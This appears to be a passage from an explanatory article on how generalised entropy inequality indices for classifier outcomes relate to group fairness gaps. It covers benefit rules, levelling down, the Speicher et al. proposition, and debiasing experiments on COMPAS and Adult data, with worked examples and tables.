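Suppose 10 of 100 such applicants would repay. A lender that refuses everyone is 90 per cent accurate and has an index of 0.056, while one that accepts everyone is 10 per cent accurate and has an index of 0.012. Refusing everyone gives 90 people a benefit of 1 and 10 people a benefit of 0. Accepting everyone gives each person one unit more, so the variance stays the same but the mean rises from 0.9 to 1.9, which lowers the index. The gap in accuracy widens as the base rate falls. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the lender that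 accepts everyone would still be the more equal of the two, but it would be right 1 per cent of the time and the other lender 99 per cent.

A different alpha would not help. In a related proof, Speicher and colleagues compare refusing everyone with a lottery, which in this example would approve 90 per cent of applicants at random. If everyone is refused, doubling every benefit leaves 90 people with 2 and 10 with 0, and the index stays the same because it is scale-invariant. If nine of the people with 2 then each give one unit to a different person with 0, the index falls, by the transfer principle. Now 81 people have 2, 18 have 1 and one has 0, which is what the lottery produces on average. The proof does not depend on the value of alpha, so the problem comes from combining this benefit rule with a scale-invariant index.

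The same thing happens in real data. About 55 per cent of the criminal defendants in COMPAS, a dataset from the news organisation ProPublica, have the favourable label, which means they committed no new crime within two years. Speicher and colleagues trained three classifiers on this dataset, with accuracies of 65 to 67 per cent and indices of 0.134 to 0.151. By the formula above, a court that released everyone would be about 55 per cent accurate and have an index of about 0.06. That index is better than those of all three classifiers, although Speicher and colleagues had used such a court as an objection to the similarity condition.

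Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, report a similar result for the Atkinson index. When perfect prediction is impossible, the classifier with the lowest index accepts everyone. They also argue that comparing models by inequality is misleading when their mean benefits differ. In their example, one model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first is perfectly equal, but four of the five people do better under the second.

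Heidari and colleagues propose measuring welfare instead of inequality, by raising each benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and taking the average. This average rises when anyone's benefit rises, and also when benefits become more equal around the same mean. But accepting everyone maximises welfare too, even when a perfect classifier is available, so neither measure can safely be the only goal. Heidari and colleagues minimise prediction error while requiring a minimum level of welfare, and Jin and colleagues do so while capping the inequality index.

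### Do labels show what people deserve?

The benefit rule treats each label as deserved. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) find the same assumption behind equalised odds. They define advantage as the utility a person receives minus the utility that person ought to receive, given only the factors for which the person is morally accountable. If the decision *ŷ* represents the utility received and the true label *y* represents the utility deserved, the advantage is *ŷ* − *y*, which is the benefit rule without the added 1.

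Like Fleisher, they object that past injustice may have shaped the labels. If someone would default on a loan because discrimination has kept them out of steady work, refusing them the loan is a correct decision under the rule.

Luck can also affect labels. As Heidari and colleagues observe, the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, although only some of them crash. By the same reasoning, two borrowers who pose the same risk deserve the same treatment, even if one later loses a job and defaults. But if a lender approves both, the benefit rule gives them different benefits. In the example of 100 identical applicants, the index is still 0.056 when a lender refuses everyone, even though it treats them all alike. The index therefore partly measures unpredictable events in people's lives, which no lender can remove by treating applicants more consistently.

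The rule also requires that everyone prefers the favourable decision. Heidari and colleagues give the example of an invasive medical examination that helps patients who have a disease and harms those who don't. If the examination counts as the favourable decision, the rule gives a healthy patient who undergoes it the highest possible benefit, 2.

The natural response is to change the benefit function. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) recommends demographic parity where historical data are likely to reflect prejudice and people disagree about the ground truth, as in hiring, lending and access to education. Setting the benefit equal to the decision suits these cases because it ignores the label, but it also counts every refusal as a loss, even when the applicant would have defaulted. For medicine, *Fairboard* (2026) defines the benefit as how well a model performs for each patient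 and applies seven inequality indices to it, including generalised entropy at alpha = 2. A needless examination then no longer counts as a gain, but someone still has to decide what good performance is.

### How much is each outcome worth?

Even if the labels are right, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are a choice. Speicher and colleagues accept this and say the values should depend on context. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, which shares two authors with their paper, allows any numbers that rank false negatives lowest, followed by true negatives, true positives and false positives, though true negatives and true positives may tie. Its experiment on COMPAS uses 1.5 instead of 2 for a false positive.

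This small change can reverse a comparison. Suppose one lender's only errors are wrongful refusals, in 5 per cent of its decisions, and another's are undeserved approvals, in 20 per cent. If a false positive is worth 2, their indices are 0.026 and 0.056, so the first lender distributes benefits more equally. If it is worth 1.5, the second lender's index falls to 0.017 while the first's is unchanged, so the second distributes benefits more equally.

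*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* departs further from the original rule by assigning a benefit of 1 to a correct decision and 0 to any error. With these benefits, the index at alpha = 2 equals (1 − accuracy)/(2 × accuracy). It therefore ranks classifiers exactly as accuracy does, and only its split by group adds information beyond accuracy.

All these rules also give the same error the same value for everyone. Hossain and colleagues discuss a proposal to make the harm assigned to a wrongful refusal depend on the applicant's wealth, and show that their framework can include it. They acknowledge that economists who study fair division usually avoid comparing utilities between people, because each person's utility may be on a different scale, but they argue that in machine learning one can often express utility as money or as the probability of getting the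 preferred outcome. That is plausible for loans but less so for pretrial detention, where one defendant may lose a job because of a week in jail that affects another very little.

### Wrongful refusals and the mean log deviation

An evaluator who cares most about the people who benefit least might choose alpha = 0, the mean log deviation, but a single wrongful refusal makes that index infinite. The *generalized_entropy_error* function in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, uses the same benefit rule. It defaults to alpha = 2, but alpha = 0 is also a documented option.

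Economists have the same difficulty with zero incomes. The World Bank's Poverty and Inequality Platform replaces them with 1, according to *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026). Doing this with classifier benefits would give every wrongful refusal the same benefit as a correct decision. A smaller substitute avoids that, but the result then depends on an arbitrary choice. With 20 per cent false negatives and no other errors, replacing 0 with 0.01 gives a mean log deviation of 0.70, and replacing it with 0.0001 gives 1.62. The Theil index (alpha = 1) can handle zeros because *b* ln *b* approaches zero as *b* does. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) uses it with the original benefit rule.

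Jin and colleagues instead change the rule to

$$b_i = a(\hat{y}_i - y_i) + c, \qquad c - a \ge 1,$$

with *a* positive. A false negative is now worth *c* − *a*, which is at least 1, so every index in the family is finite. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 2, for instance, the benefits are 1, 2 and 3.

This approach requires another arbitrary choice, the ratio *c*/*a*. Jin and colleagues proved that a larger ratio gives a tighter bound on how far the index in a sample can differ from its true value. They also warn that too large a ratio makes the index so small that unfairness becomes hard to detect. With 20 per cent false negatives, the index at alpha = 2 falls from 0.125 under the original rule to 0.025 when the ratio is 2 and 0.003 when it is 5. A larger ratio also narrows the relative difference between the two kinds of error. The index for 20 per cent false negatives is 2.25 times the index for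 20 per cent false positives under the original rule, about 1.5 times when the ratio is 2 and about 1.2 times when it is 5.

Even after rescaling, a lender that accepts everyone has a lower inequality index than one that refuses everyone. Accepting everyone instead of refusing them still adds the same amount to each person's benefit, which raises the mean without changing the variance. With a 10 per cent base rate and benefits of 1, 2 and 3, the index is 0.012 for refusing everyone and 0.005 for accepting everyone.

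## Why can closing a group gap leave individual inequality unchanged or raise it?

Overall inequality is the sum of the between-group and within-group components. Closing the gap in mean benefit removes the between-group component, so overall inequality falls unless the within-group component rises by at least as much. Whether it does depends on whose outcomes change. The group gap doesn't capture this because it depends only on the group means, and a debiasing method can reach the same means by changing different people's outcomes. Small examples at alpha = 2 show how differently the two measures can change.

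### A fixed number of places

A lender has money for 20 loans and 100 applicants, 50 in group A and 50 in group B. Let the benefit be the decision itself, so a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. This is the benefit function that matches demographic parity. Write *s* for the overall selection rate. The mean benefit is *s*, and the mean squared benefit is also *s*, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. Hence

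$$GE_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s}{s^2}-1\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s}-1\right).$$

With 20 loans for 100 people, *s* is 0.2 and the index is 2.0, whoever gets the loans:

| Loans to A and B | Between-group component | Within-group component | Overall inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 2.000 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 2.000 |
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

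Moving from 15 loans in A and 5 in B to 10 in each closes the gap by giving five loans to people in B instead of people in A. There are still 20 people with a loan and 80 without, so inequality among individuals is unchanged. The part of it that was between the groups is now within them.

The same result holds for any index with anonymity and replication invariance, because such an index depends only on the share of people who get a loan, *s*. The Gini coefficient, for example, is 1 − *s*, or 0.8, in every row.

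The result changes under the label-based rule of Speicher and colleagues, which assigns 0 to a wrongful refusal, 1 to a correct decision and 2 to an undeserved approval. The number of false positives minus the number of false negatives always equals the number of loans minus the number of people who would repay. Both of the latter numbers are fixed here, so by the formula in the previous section the index depends only on the total number of errors.

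Suppose that 15 people in A and 5 in B would repay, and the lender approved exactly those 20, so the index is zero. Approving 10 from each group instead means refusing 5 people in A who would have repaid and approving 5 in B who will default, which raises the index to 0.05. Now suppose that 10 people in each group would repay, and the lender approved all 10 of those in A, 5 others in A who would default, and only 5 of the 10 in B. Approving 10 from each group can then correct all 10 errors and lower the index from 0.05 to zero. So when places are scarce, closing the gap reduces this kind of inequality only if it also makes the decisions more accurate.

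*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down, in which a method makes the better-off group worse off unnecessarily, from losses that scarcity makes unavoidable. The losses in the lending example are of the second kind, because five people in A had to lose their loans for five people in B to gain them.

### Several routes to the same parity

A lender that can vary its number of loans has more ways to close a gap. Suppose that there are ten people in each group and that five of them would repay. The lender makes one false negative and one false positive in A, and three false negatives and one false positive in B. Under the label-based rule, the mean benefits are 1.0 and 0.8. The index is 0.179, of which the between-group component makes up only 0.006. Each change in this table makes the mean benefits equal:

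| Change | False negatives in A, B | False positives in A, B | Mean benefit in A, B | Overall inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.179 |
| Correct two wrongful refusals in B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.100 |
| Correct one wrongful refusal in B and add one in A | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.179 |
| Add two undeserved approvals in B | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.200 |
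| Add two wrongful refusals in A | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.281 |

Correcting errors in B lowers the index. Moving one wrongful refusal from B to A leaves it unchanged, because the index doesn't depend on who receives each error and the total number of each kind of error stays the same.

Approving two people in B who do not deserve a loan raises the index, even though nobody loses anything. The three people in B whom the lender wrongly refused still have no loan. Adding wrongful refusals in A raises the index most. This is levelling down, since A loses and B gains nothing.

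Individual inequality can fall or rise even under a stricter group criterion. All four changes also achieve demographic parity, and all except the undeserved approvals achieve equalised odds. An evaluator who knew only that a method had achieved equalised odds could not tell whether the index had fallen to 0.100 or risen to 0.281.

### Taking from the badly off

A method can also close a gap by moving benefit from a worse-off person to a better-off one. Suppose two people in group A have benefits of 1 and 9, and two in group B have 2 and 6. The group means are 5 and 4. If a method takes 0.5 from the person with 1 and gives it to the person with 6, the means become 4.75 and 4.25, which halves the gap, but the inequality index rises from 0.253 to 0.287. Moving another 0.5 between the same two people closes the gap completely and raises the index to 0.327.

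Economists call this a regressive transfer, because it takes from someone with less and gives to someone with more. By the transfer principle, it increases every index in the generalised entropy family. If the method had instead moved 0.5 from the person with 9 to the other person in B, who has 2, the gap would also have halved, but the index would have fallen to 0.213.

The same thing can happen with a classifier's errors. Suppose a lender makes one mistake in each group of ten, an undeserved approval in A and a wrongful refusal in B. The mean benefits are 1.1 and 0.9, and the index is 0.05. If the lender also wrongly refuses someone else in A and wrongly approves someone else in B, both means become 1 and the gap closes, but the index doubles to 0.10. Correcting the two original mistakes instead would have closed the gap and reduced the index to zero.

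### Less inequality with a wider gap

Reducing individual inequality can just as easily open a group gap. Suppose a lender makes two wrongful refusals in each group of ten and no other errors. Both groups have a mean benefit of 0.8, and the index is 0.125. The lender then obtains better records for group A and corrects both errors there. No one is worse off, and the index falls to 0.056. But the mean benefit rises to 1.0 in A and stays at 0.8 in B, a gap of 0.2. If five people in each group deserve approval, the true positive rate is now 1.0 in A and 0.6 in B, a gap of 0.4 in equal opportunity.

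An evaluator who looked only at the gap would reject this improvement. The lender could restore parity by making its two errors in A again, which would return the index to 0.125, or by correcting the two errors in B, which would reduce the index to zero.

### When both measures must move together

If everyone within each group receives the same benefit, the within-group component is zero and overall inequality equals the between-group component. Narrowing the gap between two such groups then always lowers the index, provided the mean benefit stays constant. Jin and colleagues note the extreme case, in which each person is a group of one.

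The two measures also fall together in the earlier example, where a government adds 10 to every income in the poorer group and subtracts 10 from every income in the richer group. At alpha = 2, the index falls by exactly as much as the between-group component. A lender cannot spread benefit so evenly, because changing a decision changes one person's benefit by a whole unit.

A more realistic case follows from the transfer principle. If a method moves benefit only from people in the better-off group to people in the worse-off group who have less than they do, and stops before the givers or their group fall behind, group disparity and individual inequality must both fall. Under the label-based rule, such a transfer corrects an undeserved approval in the better-off group and a wrongful refusal in the worse-off group at the same time, so benefits of 2 and 0 become 1 and 1.

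Low overall inequality also limits the gap, because the between-group component can never exceed the total. For two groups that make up shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the population, rearranging the formula for that component gives

$$|\mu_A-\mu_B| \le \mu\sqrt{\frac{2\,GE_2}{p_A\,p_B}}.$$

With groups of equal size and a mean benefit of 1, an index of 0.1 allows a gap of up to 0.89, which is a very weak limit. An index of 0.01 still allows a gap of up to 0.28. The limit also applies only to the benefit used in the index, so a perfect classifier can have an index of zero under the label-based rule and still fail demographic parity.

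### What Speicher and colleagues proved

Speicher and colleagues give a general result about the conflict between the two aims (Proposition 3.3). Write $I = I_B + I_W$, where $I$ is overall inequality, $I_B$ is the between-group component and $I_W$ is the within-group component. Among all the classifiers an engineer could train with error no higher than some limit, let $\theta^*$ be the one with the lowest $I$, with ties broken by the lowest $I_B$, and let $\theta_B$ be any classifier with the lowest $I_B$. By the proposition, if $I_B(\theta_B)$ and $I_B(\theta^*)$ differ, then $\theta_B$ has both higher within-group inequality and higher overall inequality than $\theta^*$.

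The proof takes three steps.

1. No classifier in the set has a lower between-group component than $\theta_B$. Since the two values differ, $I_B(\theta_B) < I_B(\theta^*)$.
2. Suppose that $I(\theta_B) \le I(\theta^*)$. Then $\theta_B$ would also have the lowest overall inequality, and it would have a lower between-group component than $\theta^*$. The rule for breaking ties would then have picked $\theta_B$ instead of $\theta^*$, which is a contradiction. So $I(\theta_B) > I(\theta^*)$.
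3. The within-group component is $I - I_B$. Compared with $\theta^*$, $\theta_B$ has a higher total and a lower between-group component, so $I_W(\theta_B) > I_W(\theta^*)$.

(The paper prints the accuracy condition as a loss of at least δ, although the purpose requires a loss of at most δ. The proof works either way, because it only needs both classifiers to come from the same set.)

The proof uses only one fact about inequality, which is that the total is the sum of its parts. By the same reasoning, a shopper who picks the flight with the lowest fare, ignoring baggage fees, will pay more in total than one who compares total prices, unless the same flight has both the lowest fare and the lowest total price. The proposition is true, but it compares two ideal choices rather than the same classifier before and after debiasing.

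That distinction matters because Speicher and colleagues introduce the result by writing that optimising for group fairness alone "will certainly increase unfairness within groups". The increase is relative to $\theta^*$, which an engineer may never have trained. In this example, an engineer can choose among three classifiers for two groups of ten, and the error limit is 30 per cent:

| Classifier | Errors in A | Errors in B | Accuracy | Between-group component | Within-group component | Overall inequality |
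|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 false negative | 3 false negatives | 80% | 0.008 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| Lowest between-group component | 3 false positives | 3 false positives | 70% | 0 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Lowest overall inequality | 2 false positives | 3 false positives | 75% | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.060 |

The proposition holds, since the classifier with no group gap has an overall inequality of 0.062, slightly above the lowest available, 0.060. But an engineer who started from the original classifier, the most accurate of the three, would halve overall inequality by closing the gap.

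The proposition describes the effect of changing a classifier if the original already has the lowest overall inequality available. But classifiers are usually trained for accuracy, and as the previous section showed, the most accurate classifier may not have the lowest inequality. It does under the label-based rule when the number of places is fixed, because the index then depends only on the number of errors. A lender that starts with the most accurate selection of 20 borrowers therefore cannot lower overall inequality by choosing a different 20. If a different selection lowers the between-group component, it must raise the within-group component.

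The proposition also covers only the weighted sum over all groups at the two optima, not intermediate steps or any single group. It therefore doesn't explain why inequality among white defendants rose as Speicher and colleagues tightened a constraint on COMPAS data, although they cite it for this. Experiments are needed to show whether a given debiasing method raises inequality before it reaches parity.

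### Parity that leaves both groups worse off

A method can narrow a gap and reduce the number of favourable decisions in both groups. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, studied this with a support vector machine, a classifier that calculates a weighted sum of each person's features and approves those whose score is positive. They measured a group's welfare by its selection rate. Their fairness constraint, which they took from earlier work, limits the covariance between group membership and score. For two groups, with group 1 making up a share $\bar z$ of the population, this amounts to

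$$\bar z(1-\bar z)\,\left|\bar h_1-\bar h_0\right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_0$ are the groups' mean scores. A smaller $\epsilon$ is a stricter constraint.

The constraint applies to scores, but an applicant's decision changes only when their score crosses zero. If the lender tightens $\epsilon$ slightly, the mean scores move closer together, but every applicant may get the same decision as before. In that case, the lender's objective gets worse and no applicant gains. Hu and Chen call the stricter classifier weakly Pareto-dominated, meaning that it leaves somebody worse off and nobody better off.

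If the lender tightens the constraint further, some people's scores cross zero, and they can lose approval as well as gain it. Hu and Chen traced how decisions change as $\epsilon$ falls and concluded that some stricter classifiers leave both groups and the lender worse off. They illustrated this on the Adult dataset, which contains census records labelled by whether a person earns more than $50,000. As they tightened the constraint, women's and men's welfare rose and fell irregularly, and some stricter classifiers were worse for both sexes than looser ones.

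A support vector machine has a margin on either side of zero, and training penalises people whose scores fall inside it. Hu and Chen treat everyone on the wrong side of their margin as misclassified, which is questionable because a score inside the margin can still have the correct sign. Decisions may therefore change at different values of $\epsilon$ from those Hu and Chen calculated, and the Adult curves may be less exact than they appear.

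Their general claim doesn't depend on this step, or on constraining scores instead of decisions. Suppose a lender applies the same score and cut-off to ten applicants from each of two groups, A and B. It approves six people in A and four in B at a cut-off of 60, but three in each at 70. Raising the cut-off achieves exact demographic parity, but fewer people in each group get loans.

Hu and Chen did not calculate an inequality index, but the formula for fixed places gives one because it holds for any selection rate. If the benefit is the decision, the index is (1/*s* − 1)/2, so it rises whenever total approvals fall. In the cut-off example, the selection rate drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the index rises from 0.5 to 1.17. If a cut-off of 50 approved eight people in each group, it would also achieve parity, but the index would be 0.125.

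Like any measure of benefit that ignores the label, their measure of welfare counts a loan as a gain even when the borrower will default. They also acknowledge that the Pareto principle has faults and that a sum of utilities leaves out some reasons to limit inequality. Their result shows that a smaller gap is not by itself evidence that anyone has gained.

### Why methods level down

Demographic parity allows any selection rate, as long as the groups share it. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* attributes levelling down to this flexibility. Because the criterion leaves the shared rate open, the method sets it by maximising accuracy. This usually means changing decisions about the people whose labels are hardest to predict, and both groups contain such people.

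Suppose a lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying and approves those above 50 per cent. Groups A and B are the same size, but A has two more approvals. Refusing someone in A with a 55 per cent chance of repaying adds 0.1 expected errors (0.55 − 0.45), and so does approving someone in B with a 45 per cent chance. Together, these two changes close the gap and add 0.2 expected errors. To close the gap without refusing anyone in A, the lender would have to approve a second person in B instead. If the next-best applicant in B has a 30 per cent chance of repaying, approving them adds 0.4 expected errors and brings the total to 0.5.

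A method that maximises accuracy will therefore take one approval from A and give one to B. The number of approvals stays the same, so overall inequality does not change if the benefit is the decision. Under the label-based rule, inequality rises on average because the lender makes more errors with the same number of loans. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* cites a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, with well-calibrated scores, the most accurate way to reach parity lowers the better-off group as well as raising the other.

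A hypothetical cancer screening system in the same paper shows how the gap and the index can part ways halfway through. The system detects a smaller share of future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Suppose that 100 people in each group will develop cancer, and that the system flags 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. Among these 200 people, count a detected cancer as 1 and a missed one as 0:

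| Stage | White patients detected | Black patients detected | Gap in detection rate | Overall inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 80 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.214 |
| Flag more Black patients | 80 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| Also flag fewer white patients | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0.214 |

Flagging more Black patients reduces both the gap and the index. If the hospital cannot raise the detection rate for Black patients further without too many false alarms, it can still close the gap by missing ten more cancers in white patients. This does not help Black patients, and it returns the index to its original value. An evaluator who compared only the first and last systems would find that the gap had closed but individual inequality had not changed.

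Levelling down can also lower the index. If everyone in group A has a benefit of 2 and everyone in group B has 1, taking 1 from everyone in A lowers the index from 0.056 to zero, although nobody gains. Under the label-based rule, withdrawing undeserved approvals from the better-off group can have a similar effect. An evaluator therefore needs the groups' actual rates to detect levelling down.

### Evidence from toolkits and advertising

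*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* tested for levelling down with Fairlearn and AIF360. For Fairlearn, it ran the example code from the toolkit's quick-start guide on the Adult dataset, fitting decision trees under a fairness constraint. It allowed deeper trees than the guide does so that the model could treat the groups differently. It then enforced equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. Each time, the rate rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off one. Men's selection rate and true positive rate fell, as did women's true negative rate. Reweighting the training data with AIF360 produced the same pattern, with gains for women and losses for men.

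These results do not establish levelling down in the strict sense, as *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* notes. The worse-off group gained each time, so the other group's loss might have been necessary for that gain. A further test on the Adult dataset set a minimum selection rate for every group, instead of requiring equal rates, and adjusted each group's threshold separately. This raised women's selection rate to the level that ordinary debiasing had achieved without reducing men's, so the men's loss under ordinary debiasing was avoidable. With a higher minimum, women's rate matched men's original rate, with a greater loss of accuracy. However, the curves comparing the two approaches come from training data, because results on unseen data were noisier.

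Some methods make every group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* describes a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates but lowered the average rate for every group. The paper attributes this to engineers measuring error on the training images. Large models make almost no errors on those images, so the methods had little real disparity to correct and probably only made the models worse.

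Under a settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta built a system to make the audience for certain advertisements, such as those for housing, better match the people eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real advertisements. The system reduced disparity on the settlement's measure but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. Neither the measure nor the system included a rule against a fall in total exposure. The evaluation did not calculate inequality among individuals, but if the benefit is whether a person sees the advertisement, a smaller audience from the same population means a higher inequality index.

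### Can a constraint prevent levelling down?

As a remedy, *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes replacing equality with minimum rates, so that a method gains nothing by lowering the rate of a group already above the minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) objects that this "levelling up" is not a single criterion, because it leaves open what should be above the minimum. Criteria that aim at something other than equality can also be met by lowering rates if they still compare groups. A hospital might want more patients to reach an adequate standard of care, but require only that the share who reach it be equal across groups. It could meet that requirement by lowering the share in every group.

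*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a more direct safeguard that requires equal expected utility across groups and leaves no group worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. (The printed text has "better off", but the argument works only with "worse off".) By definition, the second condition rules out levelling down the better-off group.

When places are scarce, however, the safeguard can rule out parity. The lender with 20 loans could not change its split from 15 and 5 to 10 and 10, because group A would lose five loans. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* discusses a similar difficulty, since a classifier usually has no information about how many loans or hospital appointments are available. In its test on the Adult dataset, women's selection rate could rise without men's falling only because the total number of favourable predictions could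 also rise.

Protecting each group's average also does not protect the individuals in it. In the earlier example with several routes to parity, adding two undeserved approvals in B raised B's mean benefit to match A's and left everyone in A as they were. That change satisfies the safeguard, but it raised overall inequality from 0.179 to 0.200 and left three wrongful refusals in B uncorrected.

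## What happened to both measures when debiasing methods were tested?

Reducing a group gap can raise individual inequality, lower it or leave it unchanged. To find out which happens in practice, researchers have to train classifiers with and without debiasing and compare both measures. In the first such test, reducing the group gap raised individual inequality over part of the range tested. In later tests, the two measures conflicted in some settings and both improved in others.

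### Tightening a constraint on COMPAS

Speicher and colleagues knew of no earlier work on how constraining disparity between groups affects inequality within them. They trained logistic regression models on the COMPAS records of 5,786 defendants, using five features such as the number of prior offences. They split the records at random ten times, each time training on 70 per cent and testing on the other 30 per cent (about 1,740 people), and reported the averages.

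Speicher and colleagues used a debiasing method from Zafar and colleagues that aims to equalise false negative rates, in this case between White and non-White defendants. A false negative here is someone whom the classifier marks as high risk but who commits no new crime. The method constrains these rates indirectly, by limiting the covariance between a defendant's group and how far misclassified people fall on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. Speicher and colleagues measured this covariance in an unconstrained model, then trained more models that had to keep it below 95 per cent of that value, 90 per cent, and so on down to zero.

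As the limit tightened, the between-group component fell, while the inequality index for White defendants rose almost continuously. Overall inequality rose as the limit went from 80 to 60 per cent, and at some settings it was higher than in the unconstrained model.

The index probably rose among White defendants because the method equalised false negative rates partly by wrongly marking more of them as high risk. Jin and colleagues, who also trained classifiers on COMPAS, found a higher false negative rate among Black defendants than among White ones, so raising the White rate would narrow the gap. Speicher and colleagues don't say which benefit function they used in this test, but these extra false negatives would raise the index under both obvious candidates, the label-based rule and the rule that matches false negative rates.

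Overall inequality also depends on how much non-White defendants gained, which may be why it didn't rise steadily. Another possible reason is that the constraint applies to distances from the boundary. Hu and Chen showed that decisions can change irregularly as an engineer tightens a constraint on scores.

Speicher and colleagues conclude that minimising between-group unfairness alone "may actually increase overall unfairness". Their experiment supports little more than that possibility, because they tested one method on one dataset with one pair of groups. They used ten random splits, but these reuse the same records and so are not ten independent tests. They show the result as curves without a table of values, so the size of the increase is hard to judge.

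### Limiting inequality and watching the gap

In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari and colleagues ran the experiment in reverse. They used a constraint on minimum welfare to make outcomes more equal among individuals, then checked what happened to the groups. They expected a higher minimum to reduce inequality because, among benefit lists with the same mean, the one with more welfare always has the lower Atkinson index. Five unconstrained models they trained on COMPAS had fairly similar mean benefits, from 0.89 to 0.97, and ranked the same from best to worst on welfare and the Atkinson index.

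On COMPAS, raising the minimum consistently lowered the Atkinson index. The gaps between racial groups in false negative and false positive rates also fell, eventually to zero. The constraint doesn't refer to any group, but it changed how the model treated groups. Being male initially counted against a defendant, but counted in the defendant's favour once the minimum was high enough.

The constraint raises welfare by approving more people, and a classifier that approves everyone has no gap in error rates or selection rates. Heidari and colleagues give this as the reason the gaps disappeared, which makes the agreement between the two measures less encouraging. A lower minimum would still produce smaller gaps and less inequality than no constraint, but it would also reduce accuracy, which fell as the minimum rose.

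Their other dataset, Communities and Crime, gives a different result for one of the gaps. The model predicts a number for each neighbourhood, and the protected group consists of neighbourhoods where most residents are not White. The Atkinson index again fell as the minimum rose. The difference between the groups' mean predictions fell at first, then returned to about its starting value.

This happened because the model met a high minimum mainly by adding a constant to every prediction. Suppose a model predicts 0.3 for a neighbourhood in one group, where the true value is 0.5, and 0.5 for a neighbourhood in the other, where the true value is 0.3. If benefit is defined as prediction minus true value plus 1, the benefits are 0.8 and 1.2, and the index at alpha = 2 is 0.020. Adding 0.5 to both predictions raises the benefits to 1.3 and 1.7, which lowers the index to 0.009 but leaves the gap between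 the predictions at 0.2.

Jin and colleagues capped the inequality index directly. Their algorithm starts from a logistic regression model and considers 201 cut-offs on the predicted probability, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005. To build a lottery over these cut-offs, it repeatedly chooses the best one for a given penalty on inequality, then adjusts the penalty according to whether the index is above the cap. They trained on 70 per cent of each dataset and ran the finished lottery 10,000 times on the rest.

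Tightening the cap lowered the index on the test data, as intended, but raised the error rate. To compare groups, Jin and colleagues used the Theil index (alpha = 1) with benefits of 3 for a false negative, 8 for a correct decision and 13 for a false positive. As they tightened the cap, the gap in false negative rates between men and women widened on the Adult census data, while the gap between Black and White defendants narrowed on COMPAS. Gaps in false positive rates changed similarly, and the between-group component of the index also moved in opposite directions on the two datasets. Jin and colleagues conclude that controlling the index has no specific effect on equalised odds.

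They leave open when the two should move together, but their method suggests an answer. It applies the same cut-offs to everyone, so it cannot treat the groups separately, and the gap depends on where the cut-off falls in each group's scores. In this hypothetical example, each group has ten people who deserve approval:

| Cut-off | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
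| 70 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 7 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 10 | 9 | 0.1 |

Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 widens the gap, and lowering it from 50 to 30 narrows it again. A tight cap on inequality probably lowers the cut-off. When Speicher and colleagues tested three ordinary classifiers on Adult and COMPAS, the index kept rising as the classifiers rejected more people. An accurate classifier is also already stricter on Adult, where about 25 per cent of people have the favourable label, than on COMPAS, where about 55 per cent do. So the Adult result may correspond to the first step in the table and the COMPAS result to the second. Jin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

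### Within-group inequality in census data

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, compared several debiasing methods on the same data, with 100 runs for each setting. Their own method, CNACR, changes what the classifier minimises during training. It calculates a loss for each combination of true label and group, with extra weight on people whose loss is above average. For two groups that make up shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ of the people with a given label, it then combines the groups' losses $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ into

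$$\pi_1\rho_1 + \pi_2\rho_2 + \kappa\,\pi_1\pi_2\,|\rho_1-\rho_2|,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the penalty on the difference between them. With equal shares and $\kappa$ = 1, losses of 0.2 and 0.4 give a total of 0.35, while losses of 0.32 in both groups give 0.32. The method therefore prefers the second model, although its average loss is higher. A similar formula penalises differences between the losses for the two labels.

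The three comparison methods all use a linear support vector machine. The first is a covariance constraint from Zafar and colleagues. The second, by Donini and colleagues, minimises error under a fairness constraint and handles only two groups. The third is the "reductions" method of Agarwal and colleagues, in one version for equal opportunity and another for equalised odds.

On Adult, Dentcheva and Tian drew 20,000 people in each run and measured the group gap by dividing the lowest group's true positive rate by the highest group's, so that 1 means equality. For men and women, the ratio was 0.833 without debiasing. It rose to 0.953 with CNACR, 0.948 with the covariance constraint, 0.939 with reductions for equal opportunity and 0.927 with the method of Donini and colleagues. (They also report a Gini coefficient, but they calculate it from the groups' true positive rates, so it is another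 measure of group disparity.)

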